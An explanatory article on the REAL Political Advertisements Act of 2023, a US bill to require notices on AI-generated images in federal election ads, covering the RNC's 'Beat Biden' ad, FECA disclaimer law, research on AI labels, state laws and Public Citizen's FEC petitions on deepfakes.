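# The REAL Political Advertisements Act of 2023, a US bill to label AI-generated images in election ads

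## The "Beat Biden" ad and the election law it met

The Require the Exposure of AI-Led Political Advertisements Act, or REAL Act, was a bill in the United States Congress. It would have required a notice on any federal political ad containing images or video made with generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a request. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2023, and Democratic senators introduced an identical version the same month. Neither version left committee, although a narrower successor later reached the Senate floor.

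The bill answered one attack ad, which the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national organisation, had released a week before Clarke acted.

### The ad

On 25 April 2023, President Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign in a three-minute video made from real footage. About an hour later, the RNC released "Beat Biden", a 30-second reply whose images were all AI-generated. *Republicans counter Biden's reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video*, in the Anchorage Daily News, gives the fullest description. A strained Biden voice addresses "my fellow Americans". The video's premise is that "the weakest president we've ever had" wins again, and mock news reports announce disasters in his second term. In these reports, China invades Taiwan, 500 regional banks close and the financial markets go into free fall. Migrants overrun the southern border, and troops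 stand on the outskirts of San Francisco, which authorities have closed because of crime and fentanyl.

Small white text in the upper left corner read "Built entirely with AI imagery". Engadget's *Republicans attack Biden with a fully AI-generated ad* called the label "faint". The RNC was also open about using AI, telling the news site Axios that it had never before used a video made entirely with AI. It described the video as a look at the country's "possible future" under Biden. An RNC source told VICE News that people had written the script. The committee did not answer a question about which image generator it had used.

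The ad got poor reviews as propaganda. The Democratic National Committee said Republicans "had to make up images" because they could not argue with Biden's results. Some Republican ad makers, speaking anonymously to the Anchorage Daily News, partly agreed, and one thought real footage would have been stronger. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told the same paper that the RNC could have made the ad without AI. O'Shaughnessy gave the RNC some credit for presenting the scenes as hypothetical, but thought "the disclosure could have been more prominent".

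The ad mattered because of who made it and when. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena* identified it as the first national campaign ad made entirely of AI-generated images. It also appeared during a spring full of convincing fakes. Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023) grouped it with viral pictures of Donald Trump scuffling with police and of Pope Francis in a puffy coat, and a song with cloned voices of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd.

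### What the law required

No federal rule required the RNC to add its label. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA) is the main US law on money and advertising in federal elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six seats and needs four votes to act, enforces it. FECA requires some ads to carry statements called disclaimers, which in 2023 had to state who was behind the ad but not how it was made.

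Whether an ad needed a disclaimer depended partly on who paid. The strictest rules fell on political committees, a class that takes in candidates' campaigns, the national parties and political action committees. As Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) sets out, the term covers any group that raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year and has the election of federal candidates as its major purpose. A political committee had to put a disclaimer on all its public advertising, whatever the content. Everybody else, including companies, unions and private individuals, needed one only on certain kinds of ad:

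- an ad that expressly urged the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate;
- an ad that asked for campaign contributions;
- an "electioneering communication".

An electioneering communication is a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate and runs within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. For House and Senate races, the ad must also target the voters who will decide the race, according to the FEC's *Public communications* guide. The category is meant to cover ads that praise or attack a candidate close to polling day without openly asking for a vote. It did not include online ads, so an outside group could pay for an online ad attacking a senator the week before an election without including a disclaimer, provided the ad neither urged a vote nor asked for money. The REAL Act would also have closed part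 of that gap.

FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* gives "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee" as the model disclaimer for a candidate's own ad. An ad that no candidate had authorised had to say so and give the payer's full name with a street address, telephone number or website. Television ads had to show written text for at least four seconds, in letters at least four percent of the picture's height, and candidates had to appear or speak in their own ads to say that they approved the message. All of these statements had to be "clear and conspicuous", a phrase the REAL Act's drafters borrowed for the AI notice.

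From 1 March 2023, eight weeks before the RNC's video, the FEC's disclaimer rules for paid internet advertising covered ads on apps, devices and advertising platforms as well as ads on other people's websites. Videos that campaigns posted without paying for placement remained lightly regulated. Harvard's Ash Center pointed out that a campaign could post such a video on its own site and accounts with a simple disclaimer and face essentially no other rules, even if other people then shared it millions of times.

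The disclaimer rules for "Beat Biden" depended on who paid for it. The RNC is a political committee, so its public advertising needed a disclaimer at any time of year. If an outside group had broadcast the same video that April, about eighteen months before the general election and well before the first primaries, it would have fallen outside both electioneering windows. The group would then have needed a disclaimer only if the script amounted to urging Biden's defeat. The use of AI made no difference in either case. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) observed that federal law generally does not regulate campaign-management decisions, including the choice of technology.

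Some officials, including Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's vice chair, saw no gap in the law. Cooksey argued that the existing rules covered ads in every medium and that those made with AI were "no different", according to Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would add disclosure requirements for AI in political ads*. He was right about the existing disclaimers, but Clarke's complaint was that they did not address the question AI pictures raised. Some people thought another part of FECA, a ban on falsely speaking for an opponent, might be used against AI fakes, and it became the subject of separate petitions to the FEC.

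### How the bill arrived

Clarke introduced H.R. 3044 on 2 May 2023, seven days after the ad. An aide told Fox News that the ad had prompted the bill and that it did not matter which party had made it: "It showed us the top dogs are ready." In 2019, Clarke had proposed requiring creators of AI-generated material to watermark it, according to Gizmodo.

The House sent the bill to its Committee on House Administration the same day. The official record at GovInfo (2023) lists no later action and no sponsor besides Clarke. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Cory Booker of New Jersey and Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the Senate version, S. 1596, on 15 May. Peter Welch of Vermont joined later and is listed as the fourth sponsor in LegiScan's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). The Senate bill went to the Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees federal elections. The committee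 seemed favorable to the bill, since Klobuchar chaired it and Bennet and Welch were members.

All five sponsors were Democrats. In August, Inside Political Law's *FEC seeks comment on AI petition after earlier deadlock* (2023) reported that no Republican had cosponsored either version and said a wider role for the FEC was unlikely to become law soon. Booker, one of the sponsors, told Talking Points Memo that AI offered a "rare opportunity for bipartisan cooperation in the Senate". Republicans voiced some worry about the technology, and Josh Hawley of Missouri called its power to influence elections "a huge concern". But Steve Daines of Montana, who ran the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, told reporters for Bloomberg Government's *AI Disinformation Drives Lawmaker Fears About 2024 ‘Wild West’* that talk of "knee-jerk reactions and more regulation" made him nervous.

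Clarke's expectations were modest. She suggested to Talking Points Memo that some colleagues who saw politics as war might feel disarmed by any restriction. She told Gizmodo she was "not necessarily convinced" that the sitting Congress would take up the matter at all.

### The case for a label

The sponsors publicly argued for the bill on grounds of transparency. In *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023), a press release from Senator Michael Bennet's office, Klobuchar warned of "new avenues for misleading content" and Booker argued that voters should know the source and authenticity of what they see. Clarke presented the bill as the least Congress could do, and in an interview published in City & State's *Yvette Clarke sounds alarm about AI in political messaging*, she called disclaimers the easiest step available with an election so close.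 She also told Gizmodo that requiring disclosure did not restrict free speech, because it stopped nobody from running an ad.

The RNC had already voluntarily disclosed its use of AI in the ad that prompted the bill, as several early reports mentioned, including the Washington Examiner's *House Democrat introduces legislation to combat AI in political ads* (2023). At most, the REAL Act would have forced the committee to make its notice more prominent. Clarke responded in a Washington Post interview, relayed by The Hill's *House Democrat unveils legislation requiring disclosure of AI use in political ads*, that other advertisers would not want to disclose. The ad had shown that a major party was ready to use the technology, and the next user might be less careful.

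That is a reasonable argument for legally requiring what had been a courtesy, and events that summer gave it some support. In June, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used fabricated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the infectious-disease expert. These were deepfakes in the usual sense, realistic fabrications of a person doing or saying something that never happened. In July, a group backing DeSantis used an AI imitation of Trump's voice in a television ad. Campaigns and their allied groups file reports with the FEC and employ lawyers, so a legal requirement would probably have changed what they did.

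It is less clear that the bill addressed Clarke's worst fear, described to Gizmodo as a fake video, released on election day, that showed floods and announced that officials had cancelled the vote. A foreign government or an anonymous hoaxer would be unlikely to label such a video. Labels can also be lost when people share a video. The Council on Foreign Relations post describes a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft, which first carried a caption calling it AI "imagination" but quickly lost the caption as it spread.

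### Early objections

One day after Clarke introduced the bill, the American Association of Political Consultants, the campaign industry's trade body, announced that its board had voted unanimously to condemn deepfakes in campaigns. The association has more than 1,600 members and a board of 32 split evenly between the parties. Its statement, AAPC (2023), says that deepfakes violate its existing code of ethics, bars ads that use them from its awards and urges media companies to refuse those ads. It also rejects Clarke's remedy, calling a warning or disclaimer "insufficient" and saying it will not excuse a member who uses a deepfake.

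The consultants' definition is narrower, however. It covers synthetic video, stills or audio derived from a person's likeness or voice, realistic enough to mislead, and intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions. The REAL Act did not require deception and would have covered an AI-generated picture of a boarded-up bank. *AI Content Changes the World of Politics*, which Torchinsky and Hulse wrote for their law firm's clients, compares the two approaches. Torchinsky was also the association's general counsel. The association could discipline only its own members, and its policy had no legal force.

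Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the most detailed case against the bill before Klobuchar's committee on 27 September 2023. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) objected first to the bill's breadth. The labeling requirement applied to images or video generated "in whole or in part" with AI. Chilson used the production of an imaginary ad to show how much that might cover, including a camera that corrects its own images, an editor who replaces power lines with blue sky, and software that alters actors' mouths so that they seem to speak Hindi. He argued that if cautious lawyers then put a notice on every ad, viewers could not use it to tell which ads were false, and in a small online ad it would crowd out the message.

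A rule about images and video would not cover some of Chilson's examples, such as a chatbot that drafts the script. The objection about ordinary photo editing is stronger. Clarke's aide had partly answered it in May by telling Fox News that the FEC could limit the labeling requirement to major or prominent uses of AI. That would have left an agency that often deadlocked to decide how much the bill covered.

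Chilson also complained that the bill "wraps the Honest Ads Act in an AI cloak". The Honest Ads Act was a separate proposal to bring online political ads under FECA's electioneering rules. The text of the REAL Act supports this complaint, because it contained much the same expansion and applied it whether or not an ad used AI.

David Voorman of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, took up the same part of the bill two days later. Voorman (2023), in *AI, elections, and political speech*, argued that it blurred the line between campaign ads and issue advocacy because it would apply to any ad about a "political matter of national importance". This overstates the phrase's reach. In U.S. Congress' *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), it helps define which large websites count as online platforms, and an outside group's ad would have needed a label only if it named a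 candidate, urged a vote or asked for money. Voorman's concern is better founded in a narrower form, since a group campaigning on health care might well name a senator in an online ad shortly before an election. He also argued that cheap AI tools help challengers who lack an incumbent's money.

It was unclear whether the Constitution allowed Congress to require an AI notice. The Supreme Court upheld FECA's existing disclaimers in 2003 and again in *Citizens United* in 2010, reasoning that they tell voters who is speaking without preventing anyone from speaking. The Congressional Research Service thought in August 2023 that an AI notice might survive on the same grounds, but that courts might consider knowing how an ad was made less important than knowing who paid for it. Courts could also find a long notice in a short ad too heavy a burden on speech. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down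 a state disclosure law unrelated to elections under a stricter version of its test for disclosure laws, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to its purpose. Some lower courts then applied that version to campaign disclaimers, and at least two federal appeals courts upheld disclaimer laws under it.

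## What the bill would have required

The House and Senate texts of the REAL Act differed only in minor wording. Both would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA) to cover more online ads and to require a notice on election ads with AI-generated images.

### Which ads needed a notice

The notice would have applied to every ad that needed a disclaimer under section 318(a) of FECA. These were all public ads from political committees and certain ads from others, such as electioneering communications. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Require the Exposure of AI-Led Political Advertisements Act* (2023), would have expanded the electioneering category to include any communication "placed or promoted for a fee on an online platform".

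The bill defined an online platform as a public website or app, including a social network, search engine or ad network, that sold political ads and had at least 50 million US visitors or users a month for most of the previous year. Companies that trade ad space on other people's sites also counted if that space drew the same number of visitors in total. Facebook and YouTube would easily have qualified, but a local newspaper selling ads on its own site would not.

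The bill kept the existing electioneering windows, but it exempted online ads from the rule that an ad about a House or Senate race counts as electioneering only if it targets the voters who will decide the race. A group that paid to show Facebook users across the country an ad naming a Montana senator a week before that senator's election would have had to include a disclaimer. Under FECA's existing rules for electioneering, the group would also have had to report its spending to the FEC once it passed $10,000 in a year.

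The bill would also have extended FECA's exemption for broadcast news stories, commentaries and editorials to online newspapers, magazines, blogs and platforms, unless a party, political committee or candidate controlled them.

Most of this came from the Honest Ads Act, which Klobuchar introduced in October 2017 with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, after Russian operatives had bought political ads on Facebook. That bill had the same test of payment, the same threshold of 50 million visitors and much the same news exemption. It would also have required platforms to keep a public file of political ads from anyone seeking to buy more than $500 worth in a year, and to make reasonable efforts to stop foreigners from buying them. The REAL Act left out both requirements and would have placed duties only on advertisers.

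### What triggered the notice

A covered ad would have needed the notice if it contained an image or video footage "generated in whole or in part" with generative AI. The requirement would have applied whether or not the image or footage was realistic, showed a real person or was meant to deceive.

AI-generated sound alone would not have triggered the notice requirement. An advertiser could have cloned an opponent's voice and played it over genuine footage without any notice. The group that imitated Trump's voice in its July 2023 television ad would not have needed one unless AI had also made some of the pictures. The omission looks like an oversight, since the bill set out how a notice should sound in audio ads, which cannot contain images.

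The trigger was otherwise very broad. The phrase "in part" had no exception for minor edits, which was the basis of Chilson's complaint about power lines and blue sky. The bill also did not exempt satire. In January 2026, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video that showed Representative Wesley Hunt, a primary opponent, as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the video carried no disclosure. Few viewers could have taken it for real footage, but under the REAL Act it would have needed a notice once Cornyn's campaign paid to promote it.

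### How the notice had to look and sound

The notice would have had to state, "in a clear and conspicuous manner", that the ad contained an AI-generated image or footage. The bill included a safe harbor, a set of conditions that would count as compliance, so that advertisers would not have to guess what "clear and conspicuous" meant.

| Kind of ad | Conditions for the safe harbor |
|---|---|
| Text or graphics | Letters at least as large as most of the ad's text, in a box set apart from the rest, with reasonable color contrast |
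| Audio | A clearly spoken statement of at least 3 seconds, at the beginning or end |
| Video with sound | Both a written and a spoken statement, at the beginning or end, with the text on screen for at least 4 seconds |
| Anything else | A statement at least as clear and conspicuous as those above |

The four-second minimum matched FECA's existing rule for television disclaimers, but the rule on letter size was stricter, because a "paid for by" line can be much smaller than the rest of an ad's text.

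An advertiser whose notice did not meet the safe harbor's requirements could still have complied with the law, but would have had to persuade the FEC or a court that the notice was clear and conspicuous.

### What the bill left to the FEC

The bill left the definition of AI-generated content to the FEC, which would have had 120 days after enactment to write it, along with criteria for deciding whether an ad contained such content and rules for the wording of the notice. The definition had to take account of uses with "a high risk" of spreading misinformation about candidates, elections and national issues. Clarke's aide had argued that the FEC could limit the requirement to major uses of AI. The instruction to consider high-risk uses gave that argument some support, but it did not clearly authorize the agency to exempt other uses.

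The duty to label ads would have begun on 1 January 2024 whether or not the FEC had finished writing its rules. Congress would have had to enact the bill by early September 2023 for the FEC's 120-day deadline to fall by then. Even with more time, the commission might have failed to produce rules. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2024 that if Congress told the FEC to write AI rules without more guidance in the statute, the commissioners might not find the four votes they needed. Without rules, campaign lawyers would have faced a binding requirement whose central term was undefined.

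The FEC would also have had to report to Congress on compliance and enforcement, and recommend changes, within two years and "biannually" after that. "Biannually" strictly means twice a year, but the drafters may have meant every two years.

### "Beat Biden" under the bill

The bill could not have applied to the RNC's April 2023 ad, which came out eight months before the bill's start date. If the RNC had released the same video in early 2024, it would have come out after that date.

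The bill would have covered the video, whatever the date, if the RNC had bought television time for it or paid YouTube to promote it. An ordinary upload to the RNC's YouTube channel would probably have needed no AI notice, because the FEC's rules on public communications exclude unpaid online posts. The bill did not change those rules, and its own online provision also applied only to paid communications. A copy on the RNC's own website might have needed a notice, because the FEC requires disclaimers on political committees' public websites.

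If the RNC had paid to place the ad, the bill would have required a disclaimer, because AI had made all the images. The words "Built entirely with AI imagery" gave viewers the required information, but they appeared in small text in a corner, without a box, and nobody spoke them. A version that met the safe harbor would have opened or closed with four seconds of large text and three seconds of speech. The speech alone would have taken a tenth of a 30-second ad, and a television version already needed a spoken statement that the RNC was responsible for it. The RNC could still have argued that its corner text was clear and conspicuous, but a lawyer would have had little reason to advise taking that risk.

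The bill would not have required a notice on a more deceptive use of AI that same winter, an automated phone call, because it contained no images. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received the call, in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. The law prohibits automated calls that use such voices without the recipient's prior consent. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million.

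### Do such notices work?

In December 2023, while the bill was before Congress, Perault and Brennen pointed out in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* that there was little evidence for disclaimers. Researchers have since run experiments on them. A notice generally seems to make people think less of the advertiser, but whether it weakens the message is much less clear.

The first prominent test came from New York University's Center on Technology Policy in October 2024. Scott Babwah Brennen, Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid asked more than 1,000 people to watch ads by fictional candidates, with and without AI disclaimers. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, which quotes the Washington Post's report, participants found candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when their ads had a disclaimer.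 In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target, whom participants rated as more trustworthy and more appealing. Press accounts did not give the size of these effects. Participants from both parties also preferred a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, even for harmless purposes, which is close to the rule Clarke had proposed.

A campaign industry test measured the effect of an AI notice separately from the effect of AI itself. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, using the same script but generating the candidate's voice and facial expressions with AI in one of them. Different groups watched each version with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers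 on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message "declined sharply" when the line appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. The notice reduced trust when it was in large type, but many viewers never noticed it in small type.

The association had opposed mandatory disclaimers since 2023, and the trade magazine's account omits the number of participants and the size of the drop. Still, the result on type size fits common sense and supports the REAL Act's requirement for large letters. It also suggests that a notice on every ad with a retouched background would have done honest advertisers some harm.

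Studies of persuasion outside advertising have larger samples or more precise results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on written messages about public policy. Nearly 95 percent of participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result for chatbot conversations. Participants' support for a policy rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale whether or not they saw an AI label, and the results ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it, so inattention does not explain the result.

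The REAL Act would have required a label identifying AI-generated images, with no assessment of whether the ad was true. In Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver describes two 2025 experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. Warning labels made people less likely to believe the posts' claims. But a label like the Act's, which only identified an image as AI-generated, did little to change how willing people were to share it or otherwise engage with it.

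Partial labeling can also mislead. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which unlabeled items gain credibility when others carry warnings, even after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. That research concerned warnings on disputed content, so it may not apply fully to political ads. If it does, voters used to seeing notices on AI images might have put more trust in cloned voices or unpaid videos, which the bill did not cover.

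### Where disclosure is already required

From November 2023, Google required election advertisers to disclose prominently any synthetic images, video or sound that gave a false but realistic picture of people or events. It exempted inconsequential changes such as cropping and color correction. Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced a similar rule in January 2024. Both rules were better drafted than the REAL Act in two respects: they covered cloned voices and exempted trivial edits. However, they relied largely on advertisers to declare their own use of AI, and the companies could withdraw the rules at any time.

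State legislatures moved quickly after 2023. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that twenty states had disclosure rules in October 2024. Langehennig writes that by June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, 28 of which required disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

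State laws cover federal elections unevenly. Louisiana's law of June 2026 excludes candidates for federal office, so it requires no warning on a fabricated video of a candidate for Congress. Kansas and Missouri have no disclosure requirement, and Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*, reported that AI-generated ads had aired in the Kansas race for the US Senate. Oregon's law is broader in one respect than the REAL Act would have been. OPB (2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican primary for Congress, broke the law with videos posted to social media. The REAL Act would probably not have covered those posts unless Lockwood had paid to promote them.

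A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, Associated Press, 2026) described a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. It showed AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani chatting in a park. Small text throughout the ad named Blakeman's campaign as the payer, but nothing disclosed the use of AI, which New York law requires. The state Democratic Party had complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI in ads. One might have expected an established campaign like his, with lawyers and filing obligations, to comply.

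The best national figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. By early September 2026, it had identified 164 midterm campaign ads made or enhanced with AI, with spending of just under $80 million. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found no AI disclaimer on 69 percent of those ads, which accounted for 78 percent of the spending. By 11 October, the count had reached 220 videos and $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 detected in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). More than 70 percent still carried no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million.

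The project counted harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes, and many of the ads ran where no law required a notice, so those percentages do not measure lawbreaking. They may also understate how often advertisers omit disclaimers, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers and would have missed unlabeled ads whose AI content nobody noticed.

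## The petitions to the Federal Election Commission

While Clarke and Klobuchar sought a new law, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to apply an existing one. FECA already prohibits "fraudulent misrepresentation", which roughly means pretending to speak for an opponent. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to declare that a candidate who circulates a deceptive deepfake of an opponent breaks that ban. The commission responded sixteen months later but did not settle whether such a deepfake does.

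### The existing ban

The ban dates back to the 1972 presidential election. Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads* traces it to operatives for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign, who published documents falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a potential Democratic challenger. The current law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, contains two prohibitions:

- Candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party.
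- Nobody may fraudulently claim to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

Public Citizen's request concerned the rule on candidates. Even if the FEC had granted the request in full, a super PAC or nonprofit could still have run a deepfake of a candidate if it did not raise money in someone else's name. Public Citizen conceded this in its *Comment to FEC*, calling abuses by outside groups "a matter of broader legislation". Only Congress can change the rule's wording, and the AI Ads Act of 2026 would do so.

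The FEC and the courts have applied both rules narrowly. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, issued in September 2024, gives the fullest list of cases. In one, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican who ran for Congress in California in 2000, mailed a letter criticizing the Democratic candidate under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The campaign named the real sender only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law.

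In 2014, the FEC reached the opposite conclusion about a website that attacked a rival of Doug LaMalfa, another California candidate, because nothing on the site suggested that the rival had produced it. In 1993, it had also cleared a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the true source. In the main court case on fundraising, the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" had raised nearly $50,000 by passing it off as an official representative of the Republican Party. A federal court in Texas ruled for the FEC in 2010.

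In all of these cases the offense was lying about who was speaking. The ban applies to deception by candidates, whatever tools they use, while the REAL Act would have required a label on ads with AI-generated images even if the images deceived no one.

The existing ban and the REAL Act would have covered different ads. Even on Public Citizen's reading, the ban did not apply to "Beat Biden", because the RNC was not a candidate and had disclosed its use of AI. Public Citizen objected to the DeSantis campaign's fake images of Trump embracing Fauci, but the REAL Act would have required a label on those only if the campaign had paid to promote them. Neither would probably have covered the cloned Trump voice in the pro-DeSantis group's television ad, since it came from an outside group and was only sound.

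### From deadlock to public comment

Public Citizen filed its first *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) on 16 May 2023, the day after the REAL Act was introduced in the Senate. It asked the FEC to clarify "when and how" the ban applied to deliberately deceptive AI ads.

On 22 June, the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether to invite public comments on the petition, a step that comes before any decision to write a rule. The three Republicans voted no. They objected on procedural grounds that Public Citizen had not cited the specific regulation it wanted to change, but their larger objection was that the FEC had no power over such ads. "Instead of coming to us, they should take this up with Congress," Commissioner Allen Dickerson said, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*.

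Democrats on the commission replied that the FEC normally at least takes comments. Ellen Weintraub pointed out that comments often help settle whether the agency has jurisdiction. Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* that one Democrat shared the Republicans' doubts about jurisdiction.

On 13 July, Public Citizen submitted a second *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), which named the regulation and argued the question of authority at more length. Klobuchar, Booker and Bennet, the REAL Act's Senate sponsors, joined other members of Congress that day in urging the commission to reconsider. On 10 August, the FEC voted unanimously to take comments, although some commissioners still doubted that they had the authority.

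The comment period ran until 16 October and drew more than 2,000 responses. The Democratic National Committee supported the petition and the Republican National Committee opposed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, 52 members of Congress submitted a comment asking the FEC to apply the ban to generative AI and to require disclaimers on ads made with it. Their request for disclaimers went further than Public Citizen's petition and closely resembled the REAL Act.

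### Is a deepfake an impersonation?

Public Citizen argued that a candidate who attributes invented words to an opponent is speaking "for" that opponent. In its comment, it supported this argument with a test that Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, set out in 2018. Under Goodman's test, a communication is fraudulent if it misrepresents who is speaking, lacks an adequate disclosure, would be believed by a reasonable person and is meant to deceive.

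Campaign ads normally name their sponsor, so Public Citizen had to explain why a deepfake could still deceive viewers. In its example, a leaflet from Candidate Jones claims that Candidate Smith thinks the sun goes round the earth. Readers know that the claim is Jones's, and Smith can deny it. But if Jones posts a realistic video of Smith saying so, Jones's name on the post does not stop viewers from believing that Smith said it, whereas a notice identifying the video as a deepfake would. Public Citizen therefore proposed to exempt deepfakes with a prominent AI notice, along with parody. For candidates' deepfakes, the petition would have had some of the same effect as the REAL Act, since a campaign could have avoided liability by adding a label.

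The RNC replied that the ban covers impersonation, not deception in general. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the RNC used the Trump and Fauci images as a test case and argued that the DeSantis campaign did nothing illegal under FECA unless it posed as Trump or claimed to act for his campaign. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, added that the FEC would need much political context to decide whether a picture of a hug was meant to do damage. It also said that the difficulty of telling misrepresentation from parody could discourage lawful speech.

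The RNC had the better reading of the law for ordinary ads. The law applies to a candidate who misrepresents "himself" as speaking for somebody else. People who saw the fake hug on a DeSantis campaign account might have believed the picture, but they would have known who had posted it. Public Citizen also weakened its position by writing in the same comment that spreading political deepfakes was "currently legal in federal elections".

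Its argument is much stronger for unsigned material. If a campaign anonymously released a recording of its opponent's cloned voice, listeners would think the opponent was speaking, just as Tuchman's letter was meant to make voters think it came from Democrats. A rule limited to such cases would have fitted the FEC's precedents.

### The decisions of September 2024

The three Republican commissioners proposed a draft on 8 August 2024 that would have closed the matter without a new rule. Cooksey, by then the FEC's chair, told Axios (2024) that he expected to win the vote a week later. The commission instead made its final decision on 19 September, after two Democrats, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, worked out a compromise with two Republicans, Dickerson and Trey Trainor.

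The commissioners first voted 3–1 that day, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking on deepfakes, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024). They then voted 5–1 to close the petition and 5–1 to adopt the compromise, an interpretive rule. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads existing law and creates no new duties. Weintraub cast the only vote against the compromise.

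The rule, published as the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), describes the ban as "technology neutral". The ban applies when a person fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party, whether they use AI, forged signatures, altered documents or any other means. The rule does not bind the public or the commission, and it does not address whether a deepfake of an opponent amounts to such a claim. The FEC said it would deal with particular technologies case by case.

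In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen complained that the FEC had resolved "a question that was never in doubt". The complaint is largely fair, since nobody had argued that using a chatbot to forge a letter made the forgery legal. But Public Citizen also recognized that the rule still allowed for the group's interpretation, and said it would ask the FEC to find violations when suitable cases arose.

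### Cooksey's reasons

Cooksey gave the most detailed defense of the refusal. He argued mainly that FECA gives the FEC no general power to police falsehood in campaigns, and that fabricating an opponent's words is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. He also thought the agency lacked the expertise to write good rules and had little evidence to base them on. Campaigns had made "relatively minimal" use of AI, he wrote, and the FEC had not yet handled an enforcement case or advisory opinion involving it. His point about the lack of evidence was reasonable in 2024, but the spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms has made it out of date.

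Cooksey argued that courts would probably reject a ban on deceptive AI ads on free speech grounds because less restrictive measures were available. He cited the Supreme Court's remark in *Citizens United* that disclosure is less restrictive than broader regulation of speech. This is an odd argument against a petition that exempted deepfakes with a prominent disclosure, and it rather supports a labeling law like the REAL Act.

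He also cited the "rash" of bills that would give the FEC some authority over deceptive AI ads, including the REAL Act, as evidence that it had "no general authority" over them. He noted that the REAL Act would have had the commission define AI-generated content and write special disclaimer requirements. If the agency already had such powers, he reasoned, Congress would not be debating whether to grant them.

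The inference holds for the power that the REAL Act would have granted, because existing law did not allow the FEC to require AI labels on all election ads. The bill is therefore a fair answer to the 52 members of Congress who asked the FEC to require disclaimers. It has little bearing on Public Citizen's request that the FEC interpret a ban already in force. In its first petition, Public Citizen cited Clarke's bill as a separate proposal for disclaimers and acknowledged that no such requirement yet existed.

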